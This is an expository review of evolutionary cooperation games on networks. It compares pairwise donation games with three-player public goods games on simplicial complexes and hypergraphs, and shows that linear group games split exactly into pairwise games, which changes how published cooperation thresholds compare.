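# Three-player and pairwise interactions in evolutionary games of cooperation on networks

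## The games, the networks and two ways to read a triangle

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviour spreads through a population whose members tend to copy whoever does well. Much of the field concerns cooperation, in which one individual gives up some of its own payoff so that others benefit. If everyone meets everyone, defectors receive these benefits without giving anything up, so they do better than cooperators, and copying drives cooperation out. On a network where players meet only a few others, neighbouring cooperators keep much of the benefit among themselves and may persist.

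Much of the work on this effect uses two-player games. Newer work uses games with three or more players, and researchers disagree about whether this change helps or hurts cooperators.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo all know one another. If they trade favours in pairs, they are playing three separate two-player games, and what Ana and Ben do in their game doesn't affect what Cleo earns from either of them. If they instead rent a garden together, they are playing one three-player game, because each person's harvest depends on how much work all three put in. A drawing of who knows whom is the same in both cases, with three dots joined by three lines. The three pairwise games are called a triangle of links, to distinguish them from the single three-player game, which is called a filled triangle.

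A triangle in a network drawing can mean that three people interact as a group or only that each two of them interact, and the drawing doesn't show which. *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (Battiston, Cencetti and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example with five people. Persons a, b and c act as a group, while a and d, d and c, and c and e meet only in pairs. Drawing a line between every two people who interact gives six lines, and a, c and d form a triangle although those three never act together. Treating every triangle as a group would therefore wrongly include a, c and d, while treating none as a group would miss a, b and c.

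Modelling a triangle as a three-player group does not guarantee that its interactions are more than pairwise. Pérez-Reche (2026), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, points out that a model can be described in terms of groups while its dynamics remain pairwise. In games, this depends on the payoffs. In an additive game, the group payoffs are exact sums of two-player payoffs, so the group game is just a combination of two-player games.

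### Games for two and games for three

A two-player game with two choices has four payoffs. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0 each. When the choices differ, the cooperator gets S, the "sucker's payoff", and the defector gets T, the "temptation". In *Evolutionary games on simplicial complexes*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2021) vary S from −1 to 1 and T from 0 to 2, a range that contains four well-known games. These games differ in the gain from cooperating, which is a player's payoff from cooperating minus the payoff from defecting, with the other player's choice fixed. The gain is 1 − T against a cooperator and S against a defector.

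| Game | Gain against a cooperator (1 − T) | Gain against a defector (S) | Outcome when everyone meets everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | negative | negative | all defect |
| Snowdrift | negative | positive | cooperators and defectors coexist |
| Stag hunt | positive | negative | all cooperate or all defect, depending on the start |
| Harmony | positive | positive | all cooperate |

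The last column follows from the average gain from cooperating, which is x(1 − T) + (1 − x)S when a fraction x of the population cooperates. This gain is zero at x = S/(S + T − 1). In a snowdrift game with T = 1.2 and S = 0.2, that point is x = 1/2, and the population returns to it from either side. In a stag hunt with T = 0.8 and S = −0.2, it is also x = 1/2, but the population moves away from it, towards either full cooperation or none. The stag hunt is therefore bistable, meaning that two stable outcomes exist at the same parameters and the one the population reaches depends on its starting state.

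The donation game is a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b, and a defector does nothing. The gain from cooperating is therefore −c in both columns of the table, whatever the other player does. Dividing all payoffs by b − c puts the game on the scale above. For example, b = 3 and c = 1 give T = 1.5 and S = −0.5.

For larger groups the standard model is the public goods game. *Evolutionary game dynamics for higher-order interactions* (Guo, Meng and Li, 2025) uses its linear form. Each cooperator in a group of g players puts c into a pool, the pool is multiplied by R = b/c, and all g members share it equally, whether or not they contributed. If the group contains n cooperators, a defector gets nb/g and a cooperator gets nb/g − c. Take three players with c = 1 and b = 2. A lone cooperator gets −1/3 while the two defectors get 2/3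 each. Three cooperators get 1 each, but any one of them would get 4/3 by defecting. Cooperating changes a player's own payoff by b/g − c regardless of what the others do. This is a loss whenever R is below g, even though contributions benefit the group as a whole whenever R exceeds 1. The game is linear because every additional cooperator adds the same amount, b/g, to each member's payoff.

### Networks, hypergraphs and simplicial complexes

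A network is a set of players and the links between pairs of them. A player's degree, k, is its number of neighbours. Its clustering coefficient is the share of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs of its neighbours that are linked. Dorogovtsev and Mendes (2001), in *Evolution of networks*, average this coefficient over all players. The average is 1 when all players are linked to one another and 0 in a tree, which has no triangles. In a network with randomly placed links, it is roughly the mean degree divided by the number of players, so 1,000 players with four neighbours on average would have a clustering coefficient of about 0.004.

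A hypergraph replaces links with groups of any size, and members of a group need not also meet in pairs. This suits some cases well, such as Battiston and colleagues' example of a scientific paper by three authors, no two of whom have written anything as a pair. A simplicial complex is a hypergraph in which every subgroup of a group must also be present, so every filled triangle contains its three links.

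Researchers call a filled triangle a 2-simplex in a simplicial complex and a 3-hyperedge in a hypergraph. The numbers differ because a simplex is named by its dimension and a hyperedge by its number of players. If a player belongs to d groups of g players each, and any two groups share at most one member, the player has k = d(g − 1) neighbours. A player in two three-player groups therefore has four. Groups overlap if they share more than one member, and a player in overlapping groups has fewer distinct neighbours than the formula gives.

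### Growing a network out of triangles

Several simulation studies build their networks by the same procedure, which Dorogovtsev and Mendes describe in its simplest form. The network starts with three players, all linked to one another. Players then join one at a time, and each newcomer is linked to the two players at the ends of a randomly chosen existing link. Each newcomer adds two links and one triangle, so a network of N players has 2N − 3 links and N − 2 triangles. The mean degree is 4 − 6/N, which is close to 4 when N is large.

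The number of neighbours varies widely around the mean. In a large network the share of players with k neighbours is 12/(k(k + 1)(k + 2)), so half of all players have two neighbours, a fifth have three and a tenth have four. A few early players become hubs, because a player with many links is more likely to be at one end of the link that a newcomer picks.

Clustering is also very high. Each newcomer who links to a player also links to one of that player's neighbours, so a player with k neighbours has k − 1 links among them and a clustering coefficient of 2/k. The average over the degree distribution is about 0.74, compared with 0.004 for the random network of 1,000 players. The triangles overlap because roughly N triangles, with three sides each, lie on roughly 2N links, so a link belongs to 1.5 triangles on average. A simulation on such a network therefore includes hubs, dense clustering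 and overlapping groups, any of which might affect cooperation whether or not any triangles are filled.

*Growing scale-free simplices* (2020) generalises the procedure by letting a newcomer attach to several links at once, but the game studies mostly use the one-link version. Guo, Jia and colleagues start from five linked players instead of three, then fill a randomly chosen share φ of the triangles and leave the rest as triangles of links. *Social norms and cooperation in higher-order networks* (2024) uses the same construction with 300 players, and *Reconstructing simplicial complexes from evolutionary games* (2025) uses it to produce test cases for a method that infers the groups from the play.

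Rao and Huang (2026), in *Simplicial closure fragments the explosive cooperation transitions in higher-order public goods games*, grow their network in the same way, but their players play a two-player game on every link and also a three-player game in every triangle. In the model of Guo, Jia and colleagues, the three-player game replaces pairwise play within a filled triangle. "Adding three-player interactions" can therefore mean adding games or replacing them, so the two designs test different things.

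### How strategies spread

Once everyone has collected a payoff, somebody reconsiders. Under the Fermi rule, which takes its name from a formula in physics, a player compares payoffs with a neighbour and adopts the neighbour's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp((own payoff − neighbour's payoff) / K)).

*Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (Szabó and Tőke, 1997) introduced K as a measure of noise that permits irrational choices. A player copies a neighbour with an equal payoff with probability one half. As K approaches zero, players always copy a better-off neighbour and never a worse-off one. When K is large, the probability of copying is close to one half even when the payoffs differ.

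Published values of K differ greatly. Guo, Jia and colleagues set K to 0.01, while Rao and Huang set it to 1. A neighbour who is ahead by 0.1 is copied with probability 0.99995 in the first setting and 0.525 in the second. Papers also differ in which neighbour a player considers copying. Szabó and Tőke have a player compare payoffs with a random neighbour, as do Rao and Huang, who count fellow members of three-player groups as neighbours for this purpose. Guo, Jia and colleagues have all players compare payoffs at the same moment, each with the neighbour that has the highest payoff.

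Mathematical work more often uses death-birth updating. A randomly chosen player gives up its strategy or dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the vacancy. In Guo, Meng and Li's version, a neighbour with payoff u succeeds with probability proportional to 1 + δu, where δ is the intensity of selection. Unlike under the Fermi rule, the player's own earlier payoff does not matter. On a hypergraph, neighbours who share more groups with the player are also more likely to be copied.

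Exact results usually require weak selection, the limit in which δ is close to zero and payoffs only slightly affect who is copied. With δ = 0.01, the value Guo, Meng and Li use in their simulations, a neighbour with payoff 2 beats a neighbour with payoff 1 in about 50.2 per cent of contests. The mathematics is used to find the direction of such small differences.

The fixation probability is the chance that a single cooperator among N − 1 defectors founds a lineage that takes over the whole population. If payoffs had no effect, this chance would be 1/N, averaged over the cooperator's possible starting positions. Selection favours cooperation when the fixation probability exceeds 1/N, and the critical ratio is the value of b/c above which that happens. In the populations of 48 players that Guo, Meng and Li simulate, 1/N is about 2.1 per cent, so when selection only just favours cooperation,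 a single cooperator's lineage still dies out almost every time.

### What "promoting cooperation" can mean

The claim that three-player games promote cooperation may mean that cooperation starts at a smaller benefit (a lower threshold), that the final share of cooperators is higher, or that cooperation has a higher fixation probability.

The final share of cooperators and their fixation probability can give conflicting results. In the stag hunt above, a mixed population that starts with 60 per cent cooperators ends in full cooperation, but a single initial cooperator almost certainly disappears, so the final share is high and the fixation probability is low. The mismatch is different in snowdrift games, where cooperators invade easily, then settle at an intermediate share and do not take over for a very long time.

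In theoretical work, "threshold" usually means the critical ratio for fixation, but in simulations it means the point where the final share of cooperators starts to rise sharply. The simulation threshold is a poor guide to what happens beyond it. Rao and Huang compare their simplicial complex with a hypergraph that has the same number of three-player groups placed at random. When the returns to a group rise faster than the number of its cooperators, the transition comes at a multiplication factor of about 2.75 on the hypergraph and 2.82 on the simplicial complex, a difference of less than 3 per cent. Yet across 3,000 runs near those points, most populations on the hypergraph ended close to full defection or full cooperation. Those on the simplicial complex ended at levels spread widely in between, although either pattern could produce an average final share of one half.

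The starting state affects all such averages. In *Higher-order evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (2025), three-player interactions help or hinder cooperation depending on the other parameters, and they also change which starting states lead the population to defection. Simulations that always start with half the players cooperating would show only part of this effect.

### What a comparison can hold fixed

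Replacing three two-player games with one joint game changes several quantities, and no comparison can keep all of them constant. The number of neighbours is the easiest to control. Guo, Meng and Li obtain their pairwise baseline by linking all members of each group, which keeps everyone's neighbours the same. Rao and Huang match the number of links and the number of three-player groups, but not the number of partners. Each player belongs to about three groups on average. On the simplicial complex, the other members of these groups are already among the player's roughly four neighbours. On the randomised hypergraph, most of them are not, so the player has about ten partners in total. Randomising the groups therefore also gives each player more people to copy.

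Each player in a triangle has two neighbours, but plays two games if the triangle is made of links and only one if it is filled. A player in two filled triangles that meet only at that player has four neighbours and contributes to two pools, whereas the pairwise baseline would have four games and four costs. Guo, Meng and Li add up the payoffs from all games. Rao and Huang divide by the number of games, so that players in many games have no automatic advantage. *Public goods games on any population structure* (Wang and Su, 2024) analyses accumulated payoffs as a separate variant of its model. The difference surely matters on a network with hubs, because a hub that sums its payoffs can outearn all its neighbours just by playing more games.

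Suppose that a pair and a trio both multiply contributions by 1.8. A contributor in the pair gets back 0.9 of each unit and loses 0.1, while a contributor in the trio gets back 0.6 and loses 0.4. Equal multiplication factors thus make cooperation harder in the larger group. *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates* (2025) instead divides the factor by the size of the group, which makes the personal loss per unit equal, but the trio then creates more total wealth than the pair. Both conventions are valid, but a claim that trios do better or worse may depend on which one is used. Equal b/c ratios in the donation game and the public goods game also do not mean equal temptation to defect, because a donor gets none of the benefit back, while a contributor to a public good recovers b/g. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (2026)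 describes the donation game as the stronger dilemma for this reason.

Noise is the easiest of these to overlook. The Fermi rule depends only on the payoff difference divided by K, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving K. Summing payoffs instead of averaging them therefore also lowers the effective noise. Under weak selection, a factor common to all players cancels out of the critical ratio, but dividing each player's payoff by their own number of games does not cancel out when those numbers differ. Under stronger selection, noise can move thresholds considerably. On the square lattice of Szabó and Tőke, where S is 0 and players also play against themselves, cooperators survive up to a temptation of about 1.85 when K is 0.1, but only up to about 1.66 when K is 0.5. In *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, however, Szabó,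 Vukov and Szolnoki found cases in which more noise raises the level of cooperation.

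## When a three-player game is no more than pairwise games

If the harvest from Ana, Ben and Cleo's shared garden follows the linear public goods game, they could earn exactly the same payoffs by playing in pairs, even though the garden looks like a true three-player game.

### Splitting the linear game into pairs

If Ana cooperates in the linear game, she pays c and each of the three players gets b/3, so her net cost is c − b/3. Neither this cost nor what she gives Ben and Cleo depends on what either of them does. The game is therefore equivalent to a donation game with each partner, in which she gives a benefit of b/3 at a cost of (c − b/3)/2. If j of her partners cooperate, her total payoff from the two donation games is jb/3 − (c − b/3) = (j + 1)b/3 − c for cooperating and jb/3 for defecting, the same as in the public goods game.

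With b = 2 and c = 1, each donation game has a benefit of 2/3 and a cost of 1/6, and all six payoffs agree:

| Ana's choice | Cooperators among the other two | Public goods game | Two donation games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 3 × 2/3 − 1 = 1 | 2 × 2/3 − 2 × 1/6 = 1 |
| Cooperate | 1 | 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3 | 2/3 − 2 × 1/6 = 1/3 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 2/3 − 1 = −1/3 | −2 × 1/6 = −1/3 |
| Defect | 2 | 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 | 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 |
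| Defect | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same argument works for a group of g players, with a benefit of b/g and a cost of (c − b/g)/(g − 1) per partner.

This result was already known. Płatkowski and Zakrzewski (2012), in *Game Dynamics for Players with Social and Material Preferences*, call a group game the "multiple" of a two-player game if each player's payoff is the sum of their payoffs from playing the two-player game with every other member. They prove that the linear public goods game is a multiple of a prisoner's dilemma. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, reach the same conclusion by averaging over partners instead of adding. In a trio, this only doubles the payoffs of each pairwise game.

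Chalub and Souza add that the resulting pairwise game is not a two-player public goods game, but this is true only if the contribution stays fixed at one unit. The pairwise game in the example above is a public goods game in which each player contributes 5/6 and the multiplication factor is 1.6, so each gives the other 2/3 at a net cost of 1/6. A factor of 2 in the trio therefore corresponds to 1.6 in pairs. Keeping the same factor would make the pairwise factor 2, and keeping the same factor per member would make it 4/3, so neither convention gives an exact match.

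The mismatch is larger when the baseline is a donation game. A three-player public goods game with multiplication factor R has the same payoffs as pairwise donation games with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2R/(3 − R), which is 4 when R = 2. Comparing the R = 2 game with donation games whose ratio is 2 therefore compares a pairwise ratio of 4 with one of 2, which affects how the critical ratios for the two games compare.

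The decomposition also works on networks. Replacing the joint game in each filled triangle with donation games on its three links leaves each player's total payoff unchanged, whatever the others do. Any copying rule based on total payoffs then gives the same probabilities, as long as players can copy the same people as before. When two filled triangles share a link, the pair on that link plays two donation games, so some links in the equivalent pairwise network have more weight than others. A model that averages payoffs over games must still divide by the original number of games, because each player now plays two donation games in place of each three-player game.

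Linear payoffs have been common in this literature. In *Explosive cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*, Civilini, Sadekar and colleagues (2023) consider it a serious limitation of earlier work on hypergraphs that each group's payoff is a linear function of its members' strategies. The decomposition supports this criticism, at least when the aim is to learn what joint games can do that pairwise games can't.

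### Six payoffs and two tests

A game with three players and two choices each has eight outcomes, with three payoffs per outcome, or 24 payoffs in all. If the players are interchangeable, a player's payoff depends only on their own choice and on how many of the other two cooperate. That leaves six payoffs, which Civilini and colleagues scale so that each player gets 1 when all three cooperate and 0 when all three defect.

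| | Two others cooperate | One other cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's payoff | 1 | G | S |
| Defector's payoff | T | W | 0 |
| Gain from cooperating | 1 − T | G − W | S |

T is still the payoff to a lone defector among cooperators, and S is still the payoff to a lone cooperator among defectors. G and W apply when one of the other two players cooperates and the other defects, which cannot happen in a two-player game.

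Suppose the six payoffs are sums of two-player payoffs. A cooperator with two cooperating partners gets 1 in total, so 1/2 from each. With two defecting partners, she gets S in total, so S/2 from each. With one of each, her payoff G must be 1/2 + S/2, so 2G = 1 + S. The same reasoning for a defector with one of each, whose payoff is W, gives 2W = T. If both equations hold, a two-player game with payoffs 1/2, S/2, T/2 and 0 reproduces all six payoffs, so a three-player game is additive exactly when both equations hold. The 2024 paper *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* uses a similar definition for games with more than two strategies, calling a game linear if each payoff is a linear function of how many co-players use each strategy.

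A weaker test checks only whether the gain from cooperating is linear in the number of other cooperators. It is linear if the three gains in the table are evenly spaced, which means 2(G − W) = 1 − T + S. Every additive game passes this test, because subtracting the second additivity equation from the first gives the same equation, but some games that pass are not additive.

The weaker test is enough in a large population where everyone meets everyone. Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, study such populations with the replicator equation, in which the share of cooperators x changes at the rate x(1 − x) times the average gain from cooperating. In a three-player game the average gain is

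x²(1 − T) + 2x(1 − x)(G − W) + (1 − x)²S.

This is generally a curve, which can cross zero twice between x = 0 and x = 1. If the gains are evenly spaced, it reduces to x(1 − T) + (1 − x)S, the average gain in a two-player game with the same T and S. A straight line crosses zero at most once, so every possible outcome also occurs in a two-player game.

Civilini and colleagues let a share φ of interactions be three-player games and the rest two-player games with the same T and S. Their formula for the average gain can be rearranged as

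x(1 − T) + (1 − x)S + φx(1 − x)Q, where Q = 2(G − W) − (1 − T + S).

Q measures how far the three-player game is from passing the linear-gain test. When Q is zero, φ drops out, and replacing pairs with trios has no effect on a well-mixed population. Trios raise the gain from cooperating in every mixed population when Q is positive and lower it when Q is negative. Civilini and colleagues use T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, for which Q is zero only if G − W = −0.5. In many of their runs G − W is 2.5, which gives Q = 6, so the sudden onset of cooperation they report occurs in a game very far from any pairwise one.

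### Square returns and all-or-nothing returns

In each of three versions of the garden, working subtracts 1 from a member's payoff, and every member gets a return of 2 if all three work. The versions differ in the returns when only n of the three members work.

| Return to each member | Cooperator's payoffs (2, 1, 0 other cooperators) | Defector's payoffs (2, 1, 0) | Gains (2, 1, 0) | Additive? | Linear gain? |
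|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2n/3 | 1, 1/3, −1/3 | 4/3, 2/3, 0 | −1/3, −1/3, −1/3 | Yes | Yes |
| 2n²/9 | 1, −1/9, −7/9 | 8/9, 2/9, 0 | 1/9, −1/3, −7/9 | No | Yes |
| 2 if n = 3, otherwise 0 | 1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, −1, −1 | No | No |

With square returns, the payoffs would be additive only if G were 1/9, but it is −1/9. The gains are still evenly spaced, 4/9 apart, so a well-mixed population behaves as it would in a two-player stag hunt. Cooperation takes over if more than 7/8 of the players cooperate at the start, and otherwise it disappears. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* says that nonlinear multiplayer games "cannot be studied by reduction to pairwise games". This is correct for the payoffs of the square-return game, but too strong for its dynamics in a well-mixed population.

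When the garden yields nothing unless all three work, the average gain is 2x² − 1, so cooperation spreads only if cooperators start as more than about 71 per cent of the population. In a two-player game with the same T and S (0 and −1), the threshold is only 50 per cent. A population that starts with 60 per cent cooperators would therefore end in full cooperation if it played in pairs and in full defection if it played in trios.

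The square return is unusual among curved returns because it passes the linear-gain test, since the amount added by each further cooperator rises in equal steps. *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) discusses a family of nonlinear public goods games in which each additional cooperator adds ω times as much as the one before. In a trio the gains are b/3 − c, ωb/3 − c and ω²b/3 − c, which are evenly spaced only if ω = 1, the linear case.

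### Why square returns can still matter on a network

If Ana, Ben and Cleo each choose 1 for cooperation or 0 for defection, n² is the sum of their choices plus twice the product of each pair of choices. The products that include Ana's choice involve only one other person, so they fit into pairwise games. The product of Ben's and Cleo's choices doesn't fit because it involves two other people. It gives Ana a bonus of 4/9 whenever both of them cooperate, whether or not she does.

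The bonus does not affect Ana's gain from cooperating, because she receives it whether or not she cooperates. The same is true of every game that passes the linear-gain test, since its payoffs are those of pairwise games plus a bonus or penalty that depends only on the other two players. In a well-mixed population, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to have two cooperating partners, so the bonus adds the same amount to their average payoffs and cancels out of the replicator equation.

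On a network the bonus need not cancel out, because players compare total payoffs with particular neighbours. Suppose Ana cooperates in two filled triangles. Ben and Cleo, in the first, also cooperate. Dan and Eve, in the second, defect and belong to no other group. If payoffs add up over games, Ana gets 1 from the first triangle and −7/9 from the second, a total of 2/9. Dan also gets 2/9, so under the Fermi rule he copies her with probability one half. Without the bonus, Ana would get −2/9, and with K = 0.1 Dan would copy her only about 1.2 per cent of the time. Dan's own gain from cooperating is the same in both cases. Since copying tends to put cooperators next to each other, cooperators should get the bonus more often than defectors do.

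Rao and Huang use a square return in the simulations where cooperation appears suddenly. If everyone meets everyone and each player plays the average four pairwise games and three joint games, the combined gain from cooperating is 2.2r − 7 + 0.8rx, where r is the multiplication factor and the three-player return has their larger weight (α = 0.2). This gain is linear in x, as in a two-player game, and it gives a bistable stag hunt for r between about 2.33 and 3.18. A population that starts with half its players cooperating moves towards full cooperation once r exceeds 2.69, close to the simulated transition at about 2.75 on the randomised hypergraph. The bistability there therefore doesn't require a gain that only a three-player game can produce.

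This calculation cannot explain the wide spread of final states on the simplicial complex because it ignores where the triangles are. Rao and Huang also report this spread for a triple-product payoff, where the return depends on all three players cooperating. That payoff fails the linear-gain test, so the spread doesn't seem to depend on whether a game passes the test.

### Pérez-Reche's three questions

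Pérez-Reche separates a system's mechanism from its behaviour and its representation. In a game on a network, the mechanism consists of the payoffs and the copying rule. Behaviour is what they produce, such as a final share of cooperators or a sudden transition. Representation is the choice of which variables to include and whether to use links or hyperedges. Drawing a hyperedge is therefore a choice of representation, which Pérez-Reche considers less directly relevant to irreducibility than non-additive payoffs. Similarly, in models of contagion, infection in groups is equivalent to infection along links exactly when the infection rate is linear in the number of infected members.

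Conversely, even when all games are pairwise, the copying rule can depend on many players at once. The probability that Ana copies Ben is a nonlinear function of both their payoffs, which depend on the choices of all their neighbours, so the rule is a higher-order mechanism by Pérez-Reche's definition. The tests above apply only to payoffs, which is enough to compare trios with pairs when both use the same copying rule.

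Anyone who claims that a pairwise model can replace a group model, or that none can, has to answer three questions:

- Which pairwise models are admissible, and may they include extra variables?
- What must the pairwise model reproduce?
- How closely must it do so?

A group model M* is reducible if there is an admissible pairwise model M for which Φ(M) is within a distance ε of Φ(M*). Here Φ is what the pairwise model has to reproduce, and ε is the permitted error.

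Whether the all-or-nothing garden reduces to pairwise games depends on what the pairwise model has to match. No two-player payoffs add up to the garden's six payoffs. A stag hunt with T = 0 and S = −2.41 matches its tipping point at 71 per cent in a well-mixed population. No two-player game exactly matches its average gain at every x, because that gain is a curve and a two-player game's gain is a straight line in x. But a two-player game with T = 0.25 and S = −1.25 stays within 0.25 of the curve everywhere, while the curve itself runs from −1 to 1.

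Extra variables make reduction even easier. Pérez-Reche describes a construction from physics in which an auxiliary variable records the joint state of a group and interacts separately with each member. In the garden, this could be a bookkeeper who notes what all three players did and then pays them one at a time. Every transaction now involves two parties, but the bookkeeper needs eight possible states, one for each combination of choices. The three-way dependence remains in the bookkeeper's record, so Pérez-Reche doesn't treat algebraic equivalence as sufficient for a physically meaningful reduction.

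Chalub and Souza give an example in which whether a three-player game reduces to pairwise games depends on whom players compare themselves with. In zerinho-ou-um, a children's game, three players each show zero fingers or one, and the odd one out is eliminated. A player gets 2 for being in a majority of two, 0 for being the odd one out and 1 if all three match. These payoffs are not additive, but changing the 1 to a 4 makes them additive. The change does not affect comparisons within the group, because players who all match still have equal payoffs. Chalub and Souza can make any three-player game reducible by adjusting the payoffs for unanimous groups in this way. On a network, where players also compare themselves with members of other groups, the adjustment would change who copies whom.

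Pérez-Reche applies these distinctions to two studies of cooperation. He calls the explosive transition found by Civilini and colleagues "non-diagnostic", meaning that a lower-order model can produce the same behaviour without having the same mechanism. Guo, Jia and colleagues state that pairwise games on any network of contacts cannot reproduce the coexistence of strategies they observe on simplicial complexes. As Pérez-Reche points out, they compared their model with one pairwise baseline rather than a class of pairwise models, and spatial structure was already known to promote coexistence in pairwise games.

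## The linear public goods game: how its thresholds compare with pairwise ones

The linear public goods game splits exactly into donation games, so three players should find cooperation neither easier nor harder in a public goods game than in the equivalent pairwise games. Guo, Meng and Li calculate much lower critical ratios for groups than for pairs, and conclude that "higher-order interactions enable lower thresholds for the emergence of cooperation". Their calculations are sound, but the thresholds differ because the pairs in their comparison play a different game, in which none of the benefit returns to the player who contributed.

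### From shared groups to a copying network

Under death-birth updating on a hypergraph, each group that two players share makes them more likely to copy each other. Suppose Ana belongs to one trio with Ben and Cleo and to another with Ben and Dan. If payoffs have no effect, she copies Ben half the time and Cleo and Dan a quarter of the time each. Guo, Meng and Li represent this with an ordinary network, the replacement network, in which Ana's link to Ben has twice the weight of each of her other two links. They prove that strategies spread on the hypergraph exactly as they would on this network. Beyond setting these weights, the groups affect only payoffs.

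Under weak selection, the chance that two players have the same strategy is nearly what it would be without payoffs, and one can find it by tracing strategies backwards. Each player copied their strategy from someone, who had copied it from someone else. The lines of copying traced back from two players eventually meet at a common source, and the expected time until they meet is the pair's coalescence time. Players with a short coalescence time usually share a strategy.

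The formula for the critical ratio on an arbitrary hypergraph combines these times with the number of groups each player contributes to and the share of each pool, 1/g, that every member receives, including the contributor. Simulations on four hypergraphs, with five million iterations, agree with the formula.

If every player belongs to d groups of g players and the groups hardly overlap, a simpler method gives the answer in a few lines. This method, pair approximation, keeps track of how often neighbours share a strategy and ignores longer-range patterns. Suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for a vacancy next to both of them. Each has d(g − 1) − 1 other neighbours, and the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperator among them than the defector has, because copying tends to leave players with the same strategy next to each other. The cooperator's expected payoff exceeds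 the defector's by

d(b/g) + b/g − dc.

Here d(b/g) is what the cooperator gets back from its own contributions, b/g is its share of what the one extra cooperating neighbour contributes, and dc is the cost of contributing to d pools. The sum is positive when b/c > dg/(d + 1). If each player belongs to three groups of four, the critical b/c is 3. In an infinite population with these groups, cooperation takes over when b/c is 3.3 and disappears when it is 2.7.

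### Four ways to play with four neighbours

In donation games, a cooperator gains b from the extra cooperating neighbour, loses c in each of its k games, and gets no return from its own contributions. Cooperation is therefore favoured when b/c > k.

Researchers can also build groups on an ordinary network by letting each player host a game for itself and all its neighbours. A player with k neighbours then takes part in k + 1 of these centred groups, each with k + 1 members, and so also plays with its neighbours' neighbours. Li, Wu and Wang (2014), in *Cooperation with both synergistic and local interactions can be worse than each*, showed that cooperation then requires b/c > (k + 1)²/(k + 3).

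Guo, Meng and Li compare hyperedges with donation games and with centred groups, keeping everyone's neighbours the same. Hyperedges have the lowest threshold on all four of their hypergraphs. They do not include pairs who play a two-player public goods game, but their own rule covers that case if g is set to 2. For a player with four neighbours, the thresholds are:

| Games a player takes part in | Critical b/c | Critical b/c divided by group size |
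|---|---|---|
| Four donation games | 4 | – |
| Five centred groups of five players | 25/7, or about 3.57 | 0.71 |
| Two filled triangles | 2 | 0.67 |
| Four two-player public goods games | 1.6 | 0.80 |

The threshold ratio is 2 for two filled triangles and 4 for four pairwise donation games, which is the advantage Guo, Meng and Li report. But if the pairs play public goods games instead, their threshold is 1.6, so going from pairs to trios raises it.

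When the threshold b/c is divided by group size g, it is again lower for trios than for pairs. The quotient b/(gc) is the share of each contributed unit that returns to the contributor. At the threshold, a contributor recovers 67 per cent in a trio and 80 per cent in a pair, so cooperation in trios can survive a larger personal loss per unit. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary game on any hypergraph*, also calculate thresholds relative to group size, because the social dilemma ends once b/c exceeds g.

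The number of games does not explain any of these differences. A player pays four costs in four pairs and only two in two trios, but halving both b and c in the pairs would equalise the total cost and leave the critical ratio at 1.6.

### The share that comes back

The decomposition into donation games makes it possible to compare trios and pairs at identical payoffs. Each partner receives b/g, at a cost to the cooperator of (c − b/g)/(g − 1). Let B be the critical ratio for donation games on the replacement network. Cooperation is then favoured when

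(b/g) / [(c − b/g)/(g − 1)] > B,

and solving for b/c gives

b/c > gB/(g − 1 + B).

Guo, Meng and Li published the same formula to relate group thresholds to pairwise ones. They derived it from coalescence times, using averages for the number of groups each player belongs to and the size of each group. The formula also has a simpler explanation, which is that it converts a donation game's ratio into the ratio of the public goods game with the same payoffs.

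When B is 4, the formula gives thresholds of 2 for trios and 1.6 for pairs. These thresholds are equivalent because a trio with a factor of 2 and contributions of one unit has the same payoffs as pairs with a factor of 1.6 and contributions of 5/6. The size of the contributions does not affect the critical ratio. Linear trios therefore neither help nor hinder cooperation if players keep the same neighbours and the same payoffs.

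Han, Chen and Szolnoki (2024) had already made this conversion for groups of two in *When selection pays*. In their model, players form groups with every possible combination of n − 1 of their k neighbours, and cooperation needs a multiplication factor above kn/(k + n − 1), which is the formula above with g = n and B = k. For n = 2 the threshold is 2k/(k + 1), which they convert back into the donation rule b/c > k. For k = 8 and n = 5 it is 10/3, and their numerical solution ends in full cooperation at a factor of 3.34 and in full defection at 3.33.

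The effect of the returned share is easiest to see in a cooperator's accounts at each of the four thresholds, with c = 1:

| Games a player takes part in | Paid in | Returned to the cooperator | Net cost | Given to each neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four donation games, b = 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Five centred groups, b = 25/7 | 5 | 3.57 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Two filled triangles, b = 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
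| Four two-player public goods games, b = 1.6 | 4 | 3.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A cooperator has one more cooperating neighbour than a defector, and that neighbour's gift must cover the cooperator's net cost. At the threshold, the net cost therefore equals what a cooperator gives to one neighbour. In donation games, the gift must cover everything the cooperator pays. With two filled triangles, the cooperator gets back two thirds of its payment, so the gift has to cover only the remaining third.

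In centred groups, some of the benefit also goes to players two steps away, which the table omits. Under death-birth updating, players who compete for a vacancy are two steps apart, so this benefit strengthens a cooperator's rivals. But it also goes to players who are somewhat likely to be cooperators. In a large network without loops, these two effects cancel, and the remaining terms give (k + 1)²/(k + 3) exactly.

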